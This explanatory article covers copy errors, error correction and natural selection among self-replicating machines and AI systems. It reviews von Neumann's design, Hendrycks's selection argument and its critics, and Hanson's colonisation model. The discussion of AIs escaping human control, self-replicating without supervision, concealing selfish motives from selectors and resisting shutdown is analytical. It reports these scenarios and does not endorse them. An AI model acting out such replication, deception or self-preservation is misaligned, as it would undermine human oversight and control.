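# Copy errors, error correction and deliberate variation in self-replicating AI populations

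## How a machine copies itself and what its copies inherit

A replicator is a program or machine that makes copies of itself which can make further copies. A computer worm is a simple example. An AI system that installed its own files on other computers and started them running would be another, and so would a space probe that mined an asteroid and built a second probe from the metal. The biologist Richard Dawkins used the word more broadly, for anything that gets copied, so *Darwin's LLMs*, an essay on natural selection among AI models, counts every digital file as a replicator. The narrower sense excludes a photograph that gets passed around, because people do the copying.

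Copying is a physical process and can go wrong. If a copy differs from its original by accident and passes the difference on to its own copies, a population that started from one design may come to contain many. The descendants might differ in how fast they multiply or, if they are AI systems, in the goals they pursue. Some writers expect natural selection to act on these differences, perhaps until groups of related copies become rivals. Others think error correction can keep the copies identical. A third group doubts that protecting the stored code is enough, and a fourth expects an intelligent replicator to vary its copies on purpose. Much of this disagreement depends on how a machine can copy itself and which accidental changes its descendants inherit.

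### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

The standard account of how a machine copies itself comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. He sketched it in a 1948 lecture, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and developed it in lectures and a manuscript that Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

Living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over long stretches of evolution, more complicated. This puzzled von Neumann because a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. It seems that it has to be, since it needs both a full description of the product and the means to follow it, so complexity should fall with every generation. He concluded that machines below some critical number of parts can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complicated as themselves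 or more so. He guessed that this threshold lay in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

To show that self-copying was possible, he imagined a machine floating in a reservoir of loose parts of about a dozen simple kinds, such as girders, switches and muscle-like pieces that contract. A list of building steps in binary can describe any machine made from these parts. The list is itself an object made from them: a chain of girders, with a side piece for each one and a gap for each zero. Write φ(X) for the description of a machine X. The replicator then consists of:

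- a constructor, A, which takes φ(X) and builds X from the loose parts, using up the description as it goes;
- a copier, B, which takes any description and turns it into two, whatever the description is about;
- a controller, C, which switches the other two on and off;
- a description of all three, φ(A + B + C).

The controller first starts the copier, so that there are two descriptions where there was one. It then starts the constructor, which reads one of them and builds a new A + B + C. Finally it ties the remaining description to the new machine and cuts the pair loose. The offspring has everything that it needs to repeat the process. (Burks noticed a wrinkle: the parent has now given away its only description. If the copier makes three copies instead of two, the parent keeps one and stays fertile. In the 1948 lecture building comes before copying, but nothing hangs on the order.)

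The scheme works because the machine uses the description twice, once as instructions to build from and once as text to copy. A description that had to include a description of itself would need another inside that, and so on without end. Von Neumann's φ(A + B + C) describes only the machinery, and the copier duplicates it to give the offspring its own description. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, regard this double use as the key to avoiding this infinite regress. They also compare the scheme to living cells, where ribosomes act as the constructor, DNA polymerases as the copier, and DNA as the description. The match is not exact. Von Neumann proposed his scheme several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

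The machine copies itself from a description, which does not change when it is read, rather than by inspecting its own parts. Von Neumann argued that inspecting a part means prodding it and watching how it reacts, which would change a working machine and so spoil the original.

### Damage to the body and changes in the description

This arrangement determines what offspring inherit. A machine can also contain machinery, D, that plays no part in copying. In a factory, D might be the equipment that makes the goods; in an AI system, it might include whatever sets the system's goals. The description then becomes φ(A + B + C + D). Von Neumann then asked what happens when one element changes at random.

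If the change affects the copying machinery, the system usually fails to reproduce completely. If it affects D, the replicator continues with a faulty D but does not pass on the fault, because its constructor builds the next machine from the description, which still specifies a sound D. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, states that only changes in the description are heritable, not changes in the machine.

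An alteration to the description's passages for A, B or C generally leaves the next generation sterile. An alteration to the passage for D gives the offspring a modified part, D′, which their own descendants will also have because the copier duplicates the altered text. A parent whose description changed after it was built still has the old D and looks normal, so the change first appears in its offspring.

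Damage to the copier can be an exception to the rule about the body. If the damaged copier still runs but makes occasional copying errors, the offspring inherit those errors because they are now in the text. The damage itself is not passed on, because each offspring gets a new copier built to the original plan. The view that correcting stored code is not enough stems from concern about faults in the machinery that reads, copies and builds.

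Part of a self-copying program's body lies outside the program. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that copying a file takes an operating system, which is not in the file. The program therefore relies on the computer it runs on for much of its A and B. A fault in the program's working memory disappears when the program stops, unless the program has already saved the fault to disk or made its copies from memory instead of from the stored file.

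Von Neumann wanted his machines to be capable of heritable change, which he thought distinguished real self-reproduction from the way growing crystals repeat themselves. But a review of later work, *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), observes that his own worked-out model contains no source of variation and so might never evolve. That model is a grid of cells that all follow one fixed rule, applied without error. In *Study of inheritable mutations in von Neumann self-reproducing automata*, Yinusa and Nehaniv had to alter the description themselves to follow mutations through later generations of a simulated version. Copy errors come from the hardware and surroundings in which a replicator runs, and the basic design has little defence against them. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, the design includes no system for self-maintenance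 and would be very open to outside damage.

### Copy error, selection and two kinds of drift

A copy error is any unintended difference between a copy and its original. A heritable change is a difference, accidental or intended, that a copy passes on to its own copies. Some differences are both, but a badly welded arm is only a copy error because the copy does not pass it on, and an upgrade that a replicator deliberately writes into its offspring's description is only a heritable change.

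Selection is change in a population that happens because some variants leave more copies than others. Biologists often cite Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it, which *The Selfish Machine* lists in an essay on AI and evolution: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and those traits affect how well they survive and reproduce. When the last condition fails, heritable changes can still accumulate by chance, which is called random drift. For example, a lineage may gain thousands of changes in unused parts of its code that don't affect how many copies it leaves.

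Value drift is a change over time in the goals that a system or lineage pursues, whatever the cause. Random drift, by contrast, is the accumulation of chance changes of any kind, including changes to idle code, which don't affect goals. A single system can undergo value drift without copying anything. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) uses "goal drift" for an AI agent's tendency to stray gradually from its original objective, and *Agent Drift* (2026) points out that agents' behaviour shifts during long interactions without retraining or any change to their stored parameters. This shift probably comes from the accumulating text that the agent works from.

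*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) measured how far language models strayed from an assigned goal after they took over a simulated task from another agent and were shown that agent's record. A shift in goals passed on this way would be heritable in a loose sense, even though no symbol was miscopied.

### The arithmetic of unprotected copying

If a machine copies a description of 10¹² symbols without error correction, and gets each symbol wrong with probability 10⁻⁸, independently of the others, each copy will contain 10,000 changes on average. The standard deviation is only about 100. The chance of a flawless copy is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

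Each generation adds roughly another 10,000 changes. After t generations a lineage has gathered about 10,000 × t of them. Two lineages that parted t generations ago have each gathered their own, almost never in the same places, so they differ from each other at about

2 × 10,000 × t

symbols. After 100 generations that comes to two million differences, or two in every million symbols. The formula overcounts once errors begin to land on symbols that have already changed, but this takes a very long time. After a million generations of binary text it gives 2 per cent, and the exact figure is about 1.96.

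Neither input is a measurement, and the result is only as reliable as their product. At 10⁻¹² errors per symbol, the average falls to one change per copy, and at 10⁻¹⁵, about 999 copies in 1,000 are perfect. Error-correcting codes, which use redundant symbols to recover the original text, are therefore very important.

The sum also counts all differences equally, whatever their effect. Suppose that a change in any of 10⁸ of the symbols, one in every ten thousand, is fatal. A copy then suffers one fatal change on average and has none with probability e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. If there are ten times as many such symbols, only about one copy in 22,000 works, and a replicator would have to make more copies than that in each generation for its line to survive. At the assumed error rate, then, unprotected copying produces a varied population, rather than mostly copies that don't work, only if nearly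 all of the description is dispensable.

### From a copy error to a faction

A faction is a group of related copies that acts together against other copies with the same origin. It takes several steps for a single miscopied symbol to produce one. For example, a replicator's description might limit it to two offspring.

1. An error occurs. The copier miswrites the limit as nine.
2. It escapes detection. Nothing compares the new description with the old one, or the comparison fails.
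3. The offspring inherit it, since it is in the text that they copy.
4. The altered machine still works.
5. The error alters the machine's goals or its reproduction. Here it makes for larger families.
6. The variant spreads. If materials last and every copy survives, the tenth generation from one altered machine numbers about 3.5 billion, against 1,024 from an unaltered one.
7. The groups turn on each other, for instance over the materials that the larger group is using up.

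People who expect copy errors to lead to natural selection accept the chain as far as the spread of a variant. They need not think that any particular error is likely to get that far. If each copy had 10,000 changes and each change had a one-in-a-million chance of spreading, one change would still spread for every hundred copies, on average. But selection alone does not produce the final step, because variants can compete for a long time without acting as groups.

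Proponents of error correction accept that errors occur but dispute that they go undetected and pass to offspring. They argue that a replicator can discard a faulty copy, or restore its original code, before the copy reproduces. Critics reply that imperfect machinery still has to process even perfect code, so it can introduce faults that checking the code would not find. They also question whether the altered machine still works. If imprecise machinery builds even less precise machinery, the line may break down before any variant can spread.

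On another view, an intelligent replicator would vary its copies on purpose, so the chain could start without a copying accident. This is not difficult in principle. Freitas and Merkle describe constructors that build machines unlike themselves and give them matching instructions, so the new design then copies itself faithfully. Von Neumann thought it would be easy to add devices that rewrite parts of the description based on a machine's experience. Error checking would not remove a deliberate change, because the replicator doing the checking made the change.

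Difference and conflict between copies can each occur without the other. Machines in von Neumann's grid model stay where their parents build them, and he saw that a replicator would probably ruin the process if it tried to build its second offspring on the site of its first, even though the two offspring had the same design. His remedy was an arithmetical rule that gave every descendant its own site. He added that clashes between independent organisms might drive evolution in such models, under conditions that could be quite complicated and deserved study. A collision over a building site does not amount to a faction, which requires related copies to act together.

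## The view that copy errors will lead to natural selection

The technologist Perry Metzger compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. He argued that there will be selection pressure as long as resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics. Many people expect self-copying machines to evolve for this reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) quotes Metzger's claim in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* in order to dispute it.

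The argument assumes only that replicators will eventually run short of metal, energy or computing time, and that unless something protects their descriptions, copy errors will produce variants, some of them better than others at multiplying. Selection then follows without anyone planning it or knowing which differences matter. The designers' purposes don't prevent it, because a machine that copies itself instead of doing its job still leaves more copies.

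### Space probes without limits

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any intelligent species engaged in interstellar communication would eventually build self-replicating probes. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of self-replicating machines, sets out his reasons. A single probe would give its owners access to all the resources of another star system. It could never become obsolete, because they could instruct it by radio to build their latest devices. We see no such probes, so Tipler concluded that no such species exists.

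Some readers doubted that anyone sensible would build self-replicating probes. Science Frontiers, a newsletter that summarised letters to *Physics Today* in 1982, mentions the objection that radiation in space might alter a machine's programs and memory, and so its objectives. Carl Sagan and William Newman made this kind of danger central to their 1983 reply to Tipler. According to the forum post *Fermi Paradox paper touching on FAI*, they feared that a mutation might lead the probes to destroy their makers' home world, or to reproduce beyond any reasonable limit and become a kind of technological cancer. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, reports that Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate of replication than Tipler did. At that rate, probes would by now have begun to consume a large part of the Galaxy's raw materials. Sagan and Newman inferred that other civilisations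 had seen the danger and decided not to build any.

Tipler's side needs only one exception. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, points out that fear of runaway probes would have to restrain every civilisation that ever became able to build them. He calculates that if each probe builds two more in every generation and goes on working, 24 generations yield 424 billion probes. That is enough to fill the Galaxy, and it would take about a million years. (The figure adds together the populations of all the generations, so it counts surviving probes more than once. The last generation alone numbers 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, which leaves the conclusion unchanged.)

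Ellery also expects copy errors to do little harm. Most mutations would break a probe rather than improve it, redundancy could stop the rest, and 24 generations are too few for probes to evolve into predators and prey. The small number of generations is a good reason not to fear elaborate new behaviour, but it is a weaker answer to Sagan and Newman, who worried about probes that stop obeying a limit, since one breakage might be enough for that. If a variant builds three probes per generation where the others build two, its numbers quadruple each generation, counting the parents, while theirs triple, so over 24 generations it grows about a thousandfold relative to them.

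### AI systems in a competitive market

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection will also shape AI. He claims that AI development meets each of Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems will vary, because armies, companies and individual users want different things from them. New systems will resemble old ones, because developers reuse code, data and training methods. Some will spread further than others, because people buy and imitate what works. He compares this to the history of web browsers, in which Internet Explorer died out and Microsoft replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as its rival Chrome.

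Hendrycks argues that if the conditions for natural selection hold, selection is certain to occur, but its strength is uncertain. He says it will be strong if AIs adapt quickly, there are many different kinds, and companies or countries compete intensely. He adds that several generations of AIs could pass in minutes, whereas a human generation takes decades.

Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. If one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a less scrupulous rival tells its AI not to get caught, the rival's AI has more options. It may seldom break the law, but it will do better when breaking the law helps, and other companies will feel pressure to adopt similar AIs. Once AIs build other AIs, Hendrycks expects the systems least constrained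 by their original programmers to improve fastest and drift furthest from what those programmers intended. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, gives an example without rule-breaking, in which an AI helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs. This is selfish in his sense because it reduces human control.

Hendrycks's argument hardly depends on copy errors. He attributes variation to people who customise their systems and later to AIs that redesign one another, so selection could occur even if computers copied every file perfectly. His argument therefore gives little support to the narrower claim that copy errors will start natural selection.

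### A society of paperclip makers

In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun imagines a society of paperclip maximisers that copy themselves. The paperclip maximiser is a well-known thought experiment about an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips, and which turns everything within reach into the means of making them. If all the machines ran identical software, they might cooperate almost perfectly. But unless a central authority enforced the goal, one machine might put slightly more energy into copying itself and slightly less into paperclips. Another might save material by making smaller paperclips. The machines that reproduced best would take over, and paperclip-making might persist as an inherited habit that no longer helped them.

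Arun thinks the society would be more like a single body if it had a central controller. Mutations would still occur, and some parts would go rogue, as cells do in cancer. The controller would destroy many of these but tolerate others, especially where removing them would be more trouble than leaving them alone. A small ecosystem of rogue machines might then develop in and around the larger system, just elusive enough to survive its defences.

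The essay is speculation, and Arun gives no estimate of how often such changes would happen, but he describes a clear way for selection to cause value drift. In his story, making paperclips takes energy, and a machine that neglects this goal can use that energy to copy itself instead. The goal fades even though no machine rejects it. How quickly it fades will depend on how many extra copies a machine makes by neglecting the goal and how reliably those copies inherit the neglect.

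### Price's equation

The population geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates these two influences. Let zᵢ be the value of some trait in machine i, such as the share of its energy that it spends on copying. Let wᵢ be the number of copies that it leaves, and zᵢ′ the average value of the trait in those copies. A bar marks an average over the whole population, and E also stands for an average. From one generation to the next, the average trait changes by

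z̄′ − z̄ = Cov(wᵢ/w̄, zᵢ) + E[(wᵢ/w̄) × (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)]

The covariance term is positive if machines with more of the trait tend to leave more copies than average, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Selection can explain this part of the change. The transmission term is the average difference between copies and their originals, weighted by the number of copies each machine leaves. It is zero if every copy matches its original. Yudkowsky works with the covariance term alone and mentions the transmission term as a correction, but both terms matter for a population with copy errors.

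Suppose that in a population of 1,000 machines, 990 make two copies each and ten variants make three, and the originals then wear out. If the variants have a trait value of 1 and the others 0, the average trait value is the variants' share of the population, which starts at 1 per cent. The next generation has 2,010 machines, of which 30, or 1.49 per cent, are variants. The whole increase comes from the covariance term, because every copy has the same trait value as its original.

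Suppose that copy errors make a third of the variants' offspring revert to the ordinary design. Only 20 of the 2,010 machines are then variants, and their share falls to just under 1 per cent. Selection favours the variant as strongly as before, but the transmission term cancels the gain. Errors in the other direction raise the variants' share. If one ordinary copy in 1,000 turns into a variant, that adds about two variants, regardless of how well they go on to reproduce.

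Copy errors also create the differences that the covariance depends on. If all 1,000 machines are identical, the covariance is zero, however strongly they compete. For a trait that can go up or down, such as copying time, errors in both directions may cancel out in the average and leave the transmission term near zero. These errors still add variation in the trait, which selection can act on in the next generation.

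Price's equation uses relative reproduction, so selection favors a change only if it helps its carriers reproduce more than others. Yudkowsky gives the example of a gene that saves an entire species from extinction. The gene does not become more common as a result, because those without it benefit just as much. Likewise, if an error in one replicator made metal more plentiful for all of them, the error would not spread as a result.

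This weakens Metzger's claim without refuting it. Limited resources and inheritance do not determine the size of the covariance, which might be zero or too small to have a noticeable effect before the machines run out of material. Hendrycks also appeals to Price's equation, and he is right that it requires only some resemblance between generations, not exact copying. But the equation only divides a change into parts once the numbers of copies are known, so it cannot by itself predict that selfish AIs will leave more copies.

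### Conditions for cumulative selection

Selection over one generation is common but often has no cumulative effect. A star that burns for a long time is more likely to be visible than one that explodes early, but its durability does not pass to other stars. Incompetent companies go bankrupt, which leaves better ones in business, but a company's character depends heavily on its senior people, who are not duplicated when it spins off another company. Yudkowsky points out that selection can accumulate over four generations at most if great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble their great-great-grandparents.

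He lists what it takes for selection to build complex adaptations:

- things that replicate;
- substantial variation in their characteristics;
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce;
- a persistent correlation between those characteristics and reproduction;
- accurate inheritance of the characteristics over many generations;
- frequent births, so that newcomers often make up a significant part of the breeding population;
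- many rounds in which all of this remains true.

Natural selection requires accurate inheritance, which DNA provides, with about 10⁻⁸ errors per base in each generation. Even so, Yudkowsky notes that a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population. A standard approximation, 2 ln(N)/s generations for an advantage s among N individuals, gives this figure when N is 100,000. The gene also has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading, because most new genes disappear by chance while they are still rare. The 6 per cent figure applies to a population of roughly constant size. Chance would eliminate far fewer variants among machines that all survive and keep multiplying.

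A self-copying nanodevice, a machine of molecular size, could copy its instructions accurately for thousands of generations. Yudkowsky thinks that such devices would barely evolve if encryption made any altered instructions useless. They could still pass on assembly faults without any change to their instructions. In his example, an ordinary device copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and such a fault saves one carbon atom and reduces the time to 999.99999 seconds.

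In the time that the ordinary devices take to double n times, the faulty ones double about n × (1 + 10⁻⁸) times. Relative to the ordinary devices, their numbers therefore grow by a factor of

2^(n × 10⁻⁸)

For this to reach a million, n × 10⁻⁸ must be about 19.9, so n is about two billion. At 1,000 seconds per doubling, that takes about 63,000 years. But a single device would need only 266 doublings, or three days, to produce 10⁸⁰ copies, roughly the number of atoms in the visible universe. In that time, the faulty devices would gain about two parts in a million on the others. Real devices contain many atoms each and cannot reach most of the universe, so they would run out of material even sooner.

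The result depends heavily on the tiny advantage he chose. If the fault cut the copying time to 930 seconds instead, the faulty devices would make their millionfold gain in about 266 doublings. A 7 per cent improvement is a lot to expect from one missing atom, but less so from a change that makes a machine skip some other task, as with Arun's paperclip makers.

Once the material is gone, selection can continue only if machines die and free some of it for new ones. Yudkowsky doubts that devices made of diamond would do this. If they consumed the Earth, he suggests, less than one further generation might pass before the Sun died. Software is less reassuring, because programs can overwrite one another every few minutes while their total number stays the same, so a population on a fixed set of computers could pass through a great many generations. *More Recent Developments* describes Tierra,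 an artificial world in which self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time in this way. Avida is a later system of the same kind.

### One change that disables a limit

A commenter on *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* accepted that complex structures might need all these conditions, but replied that evolution can have important results without producing such structures. For example, nanodevices might be designed to multiply until a separate circuit shuts replication off. If a mutation in one device's code gave it offspring without a working shut-off circuit, one step of selection would be enough to have an important result, because those offspring would keep multiplying, and so would theirs.

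Suppose that the circuit stops replication after 20 doublings, when there are about a million devices, but fails in one of them. If a doubling still takes 1,000 seconds, that device's descendants equal all the others in number after another 20 doublings, or less than six hours. After 40 doublings, they outnumber them a million to one. A millionfold gain in relative numbers takes 20 doublings here, compared with two billion for the 999.99999-second device in Yudkowsky's example, because the competitors have stopped reproducing.

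For the reply to work, an error only has to damage the limit while leaving the copying machinery intact. It does not have to improve anything, and accidental damage is much more likely than an accidental new ability. One such error is enough. If it gets through in one copy per billion on average, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one in a billion copies. A second, equally reliable limit would help a great deal if the two failed independently, because the chance of both failing in the same copy would be one in 10¹⁸. It would help much less if a single error could disable both, for instance because they depend on the same line of code.

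Sagan and Newman's warning is best understood in the same way. Probes that filled the Galaxy in 24 generations would have little time to evolve complicated strategies against their makers, but they would make hundreds of billions of copies, any of which might lose its limit. The danger therefore depends on the number of copies as well as the number of generations. The commenter does not estimate how often an error would disable the limit, pass undetected and leave a working machine, but the argument shows that this rate must be extremely low for a large population to be safe.

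### Colonisers who spend everything on expansion

The same commenter mentioned the economist Robin Hanson's work on space colonisation as a similar case. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who settle around stars, build up their colonies and launch "seeds" towards stars further out. Hanson argues that colonists' values may not matter much at the edge of the expanding region, so their behaviour there may be predictable even though they could have all sorts of values. If nothing can travel faster than light and nobody can enforce property rights over unsettled stars, a selection effect determines which colonists are at the edge. Hanson writes in his announcement of the paper that only colonists with the highest sustainable average speed would tend to stay near it. From this he derives which stars these colonists choose, how long they stay, how many seeds they launch,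 and how fast and how far they launch them.

Suppose one group of colonists advances at 10 per cent of the speed of light, including its stops, and another at 10.1 per cent. When the faster group has travelled 10,000 light years, the slower group is about 99 light years behind and finds the stars ahead of it occupied. The slower group may have used some of its resources for art, science or comfort. Colonists who put everything into expansion have nothing left for these, but they reach the new stars first.

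As with the broken circuit, a type that starts out very rare can come to dominate the frontier without evolving anything complex. This does not require copy errors if the colonists differ from the start and their descendants inherit the differences. If a civilisation instead sent out identical probes, the variation could come from a copy error that made one probe launch its offspring sooner.

The outcome depends on how the colonists travel. *Space races*, a paper on rapid settlement of the universe, points out that Hanson assumes short journeys, and therefore many generations of competition. If probes flew directly to distant targets, there would be few generations, and the pressure might produce different strategies. Hanson (2008) writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period.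 In nature, genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but on larger scales they mostly compete. Descendants who could agree on a limit and enforce it at the frontier would escape the selection effect, but they would have to do so across distances that light takes years to cross.

### Blind selection and selection by breeders

For these self-copying machines, success means leaving more copies or getting somewhere first, but human breeders can make success depend on something else. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks, *The Selfish Machine*, on this difference. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies inherit their parents' temperament, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Selection has made many breeds the opposite of selfish because breeders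 have usually preferred meek and obedient animals, and owners kill or stop breeding from dogs that attack people.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. He starts with a minimal definition of natural selection that includes breeding, but his conclusions about selfishness and dominance follow only if selection is blind, with nobody choosing which variants reproduce. They also argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that AI development is less so because developers borrow ideas from each other's systems, which tangles the lines of descent, and often make large changes at once instead of small random ones. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because nothing makes them vary, although some spread better than others. The two also say Hendrycks does not make clear whether the mutations in AI evolution would come from copying errors or from designers.

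Hendrycks had anticipated part of this objection in an appendix. He argues that companies in a competitive market are not free to choose as breeders are, because they have to pick the AI that keeps them in business, so their choice amounts to natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that the market may reward safety. Airlines compete hard for passengers, and flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators punish them. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since people use it for so many purposes and understand so little of how it works inside. But selecting for safe AI may not require that understanding, since breeders can select for tameness without understanding genetics.

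A breeder needs to recognise tameness, and an AI that understood the selection criteria might imitate it. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide selfish motives only if it already had some, so deception cannot explain where selfishness comes from. That is a fair reply to the claim that selection would make harmless AIs selfish, but it is less convincing if a copy error or a flaw in training introduces the first trace of selfishness. People who select on visible behaviour would then favour the systems that best conceal their selfishness. Boudry and Friederich respond that, for this to be a Darwinian process, selfishness would have to build up gradually over many generations without the designers ever noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no good reason to expect that.

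If they are right, an AI's goals will depend on what its selectors want, which doesn't guarantee safety, since an army might breed AIs for lethality. In his essay version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry adds that domestication has limits in animals because breeders began with creatures that natural selection had already shaped, so dogs still bite and cattle still struggle when people try to slaughter them. AI systems have no such ancestry, and he thinks developers should aim for machines without any instinct for self-preservation.

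The comparison holds only while people control which systems reproduce. Boudry and Friederich use that control as their test of domestication, and they call an animal population that escapes it feral. When they wrote, people decided which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. Blind selection could take over if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and if the copies varied and competed for computing time and money. In that case, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about the danger. After many generations of such competition, AIs might well try to preserve themselves and resist being switched off.

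Sagan and Newman's mutant probes and Arun's paperclip makers without a controller are feral by this test, so the comparison with dogs is no reason to worry less about them. If a copy error made an AI under human control neglect its work and copy itself more, its owners would probably delete it, but in a feral population the same error would be an advantage. Boudry and Friederich qualify their agreement. They suggest that highly intelligent machines that had escaped human control might choose their descendants' features themselves, and they see no reason why such selection would be any blinder than selection by human breeders.

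## The view that error correction can keep copies identical

A replicator that copies 10¹² symbols and gets one in every 10⁸ wrong makes about 10,000 errors per copy. People who expect copies to stay identical accept this figure for unprotected copying, but doubt that anyone would copy a valuable description that way. Computers already protect data with redundant symbols, and a little redundancy can reduce the error rate by many powers of ten. Selection would have very little variation to act on if almost no changes reached the offspring.

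### Checksums

A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a longer text. The replicator calculates it for the original and again for the copy, and discards the copy if the two numbers differ. The simplest method is to add up the symbols and keep the last few digits. This misses some errors, such as two swapped symbols, so practical systems use formulas in which almost any change alters the result. A good 32-bit checksum misses about one random error in 4.3 billion. A cryptographic hash, typically 256 bits long, misses about one in 10⁷⁷, and in practice nobody could deliberately construct a second text with the same hash.

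A replicator that makes 10,000 errors per copy would have to discard every copy if it only checked each copy as a whole. It can avoid this by checking small blocks. Suppose the symbols are bits and the replicator divides them into a billion blocks of 1,000, each with its own 32-bit checksum. Only about one block in 100,000 contains an error, so the replicator copies about 10,000 blocks again and accepts the rest. The chance of accepting a faulty block is about two in a million per copy, and the checksums add only 3.2 per cent to the text.

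But if the parent's description decays before the parent reproduces, and the parent calculates a new checksum from the damaged text, an exact copy of that text will pass the check. The replicator therefore needs a checksum from before the damage, or a protected reference copy of the code to compare other copies against.

### Majority votes and Reed–Solomon codes

The simplest way to correct errors, rather than just detect them, is to store every bit three times and use the majority value. If each bit has a probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with a probability of about 3p². At p = 10⁻⁸ this is 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which reduces the expected number of errors per copy from 10,000 to 0.0003, or one faulty copy in about 3,300. If every bit is stored five times, the probability falls to about 10p³, or one faulty copy in 100 billion. The replicator has to make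 this correction in every generation, because otherwise errors build up until the majority is wrong.

Repetition takes a lot of space. Reed–Solomon codes, which Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon introduced in 1960, are much more economical. They treat the data as points on a curve and store extra points from the same curve. In the smallest useful example the curve is a straight line. To protect the numbers 3 and 5, the computer draws a line through them and stores the next two points as well, which gives 3, 5, 7, 9. Any two of these numbers determine the line, so it can recover the message if it loses any two and knows which ones are missing. If the third number changes to 6, the computer doesn't know which number is wrong, but only one line passes through three of the four points, and that line gives the correct value, 7. (Real codes use a special arithmetic in which the results never outgrow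 a fixed size.)

In general, a block of n symbols that carries k symbols of data has n − k redundant ones. The code can restore up to n − k symbols that are missing at known positions. It can correct e wrong symbols at unknown positions if

2e ≤ n − k

Correcting an error at an unknown position takes two redundant symbols, because the decoder has to work out both where the error is and what the symbol should be. If half the symbols are redundant, the code can recover from the loss of half the block at known positions, but can correct only a quarter of the block if the positions are unknown. List decoding raises this to about 29 per cent, but it may return several candidate texts, and the computer needs another check, such as a checksum, to choose between them. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, describe a standard for spacecraft communication that puts 223 symbols of data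 in a block of 255. This standard can correct 16 wrong symbols per block with only 14 per cent more storage.

Adding redundancy to a code can make mutation as unlikely as a designer wants, but never impossible. In online discussions of self-replicating AI, people sometimes claim that a code with half its symbols redundant fails only when more than half the text is corrupt, and that the chance of mutation is therefore exactly zero. People who make the first claim are confusing missing symbols with wrong ones. Suppose that every valid text is four evenly spaced numbers, and that 3, 5, 7, 9 becomes 3, 5, 8, 11. The last three numbers fit the valid text 2, 5, 8, 11, so the decoder changes the 3 to a 2 and produces a wrong message without any warning. Every code has patterns of errors that turn one valid text into another, and if each symbol can go wrong, all the symbols in such a pattern can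 go wrong together.

### Encrypted instructions

Yudkowsky thought that nanodevices would barely evolve if encryption made any altered instructions useless. Without encryption, a wrong symbol alters one instruction and leaves the rest readable, so a limit of two offspring could become a limit of nine. A suitable cipher mixes the symbols so thoroughly that one wrong bit in the encrypted text turns all the decrypted instructions into gibberish. A constructor can't build a working machine from gibberish, so the error ends that line of copies instead of changing it.

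Many ciphers leave most of the description readable after a one-bit error. A stream cipher combines each bit of the text with one bit derived from the key, so one wrong bit in the encrypted text becomes one wrong bit in the instructions. Common block ciphers scramble the 128-bit block that contains the error, and sometimes alter the next block, but leave the rest readable. To prevent this, the designer would need a cipher that treats the entire description as one block, or a decoder that releases the text only if it passes a cryptographic check.

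Von Neumann's design suits encryption because his copier duplicates any description without interpreting it. It can copy the encrypted text directly, and only the constructor needs the decrypted version. The machine's offspring therefore do not inherit errors that occur after decryption.

Encryption does not correct errors, however, so at 10,000 errors per copy, every offspring would be sterile. A designer would therefore encrypt the description first and then add an error-correcting code. Each new machine would correct the errors it could before decrypting, and any error that the code missed would produce a dead machine instead of a mutant. Ellery and Eiben similarly mention that engineers might design replicators in which every mutation causes a breakdown. They cite experiments in Avida, the artificial world of competing programs, in which a program cannot evolve if every possible mutation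 stops it from copying itself.

### Probes that keep their purpose

The researcher Carl Shulman used error correction in 2012 to answer Hanson's picture of colonists who spend everything on expansion. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising the universe at the same time, one to fill it with happy lives and the other only to expand. Shulman argued that the first could expand almost as fast as the second by postponing its aim until its probes had reached the farthest galaxies within range.

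The probes would have to carry the instruction to stop expanding and start creating happy lives. Shulman pointed out that they would need enormous memories anyway, for their AI, star maps and technical knowledge, so this instruction might take up only a billionth of the storage. Since most of a probe's mass would be engines and machinery, he guessed that the instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. While its rivals travelled ten billion light years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, much less than the effect of chance events such as collisions with meteorites. The expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light years out of reach, so the race would not go on long enough for such a small delay to matter.

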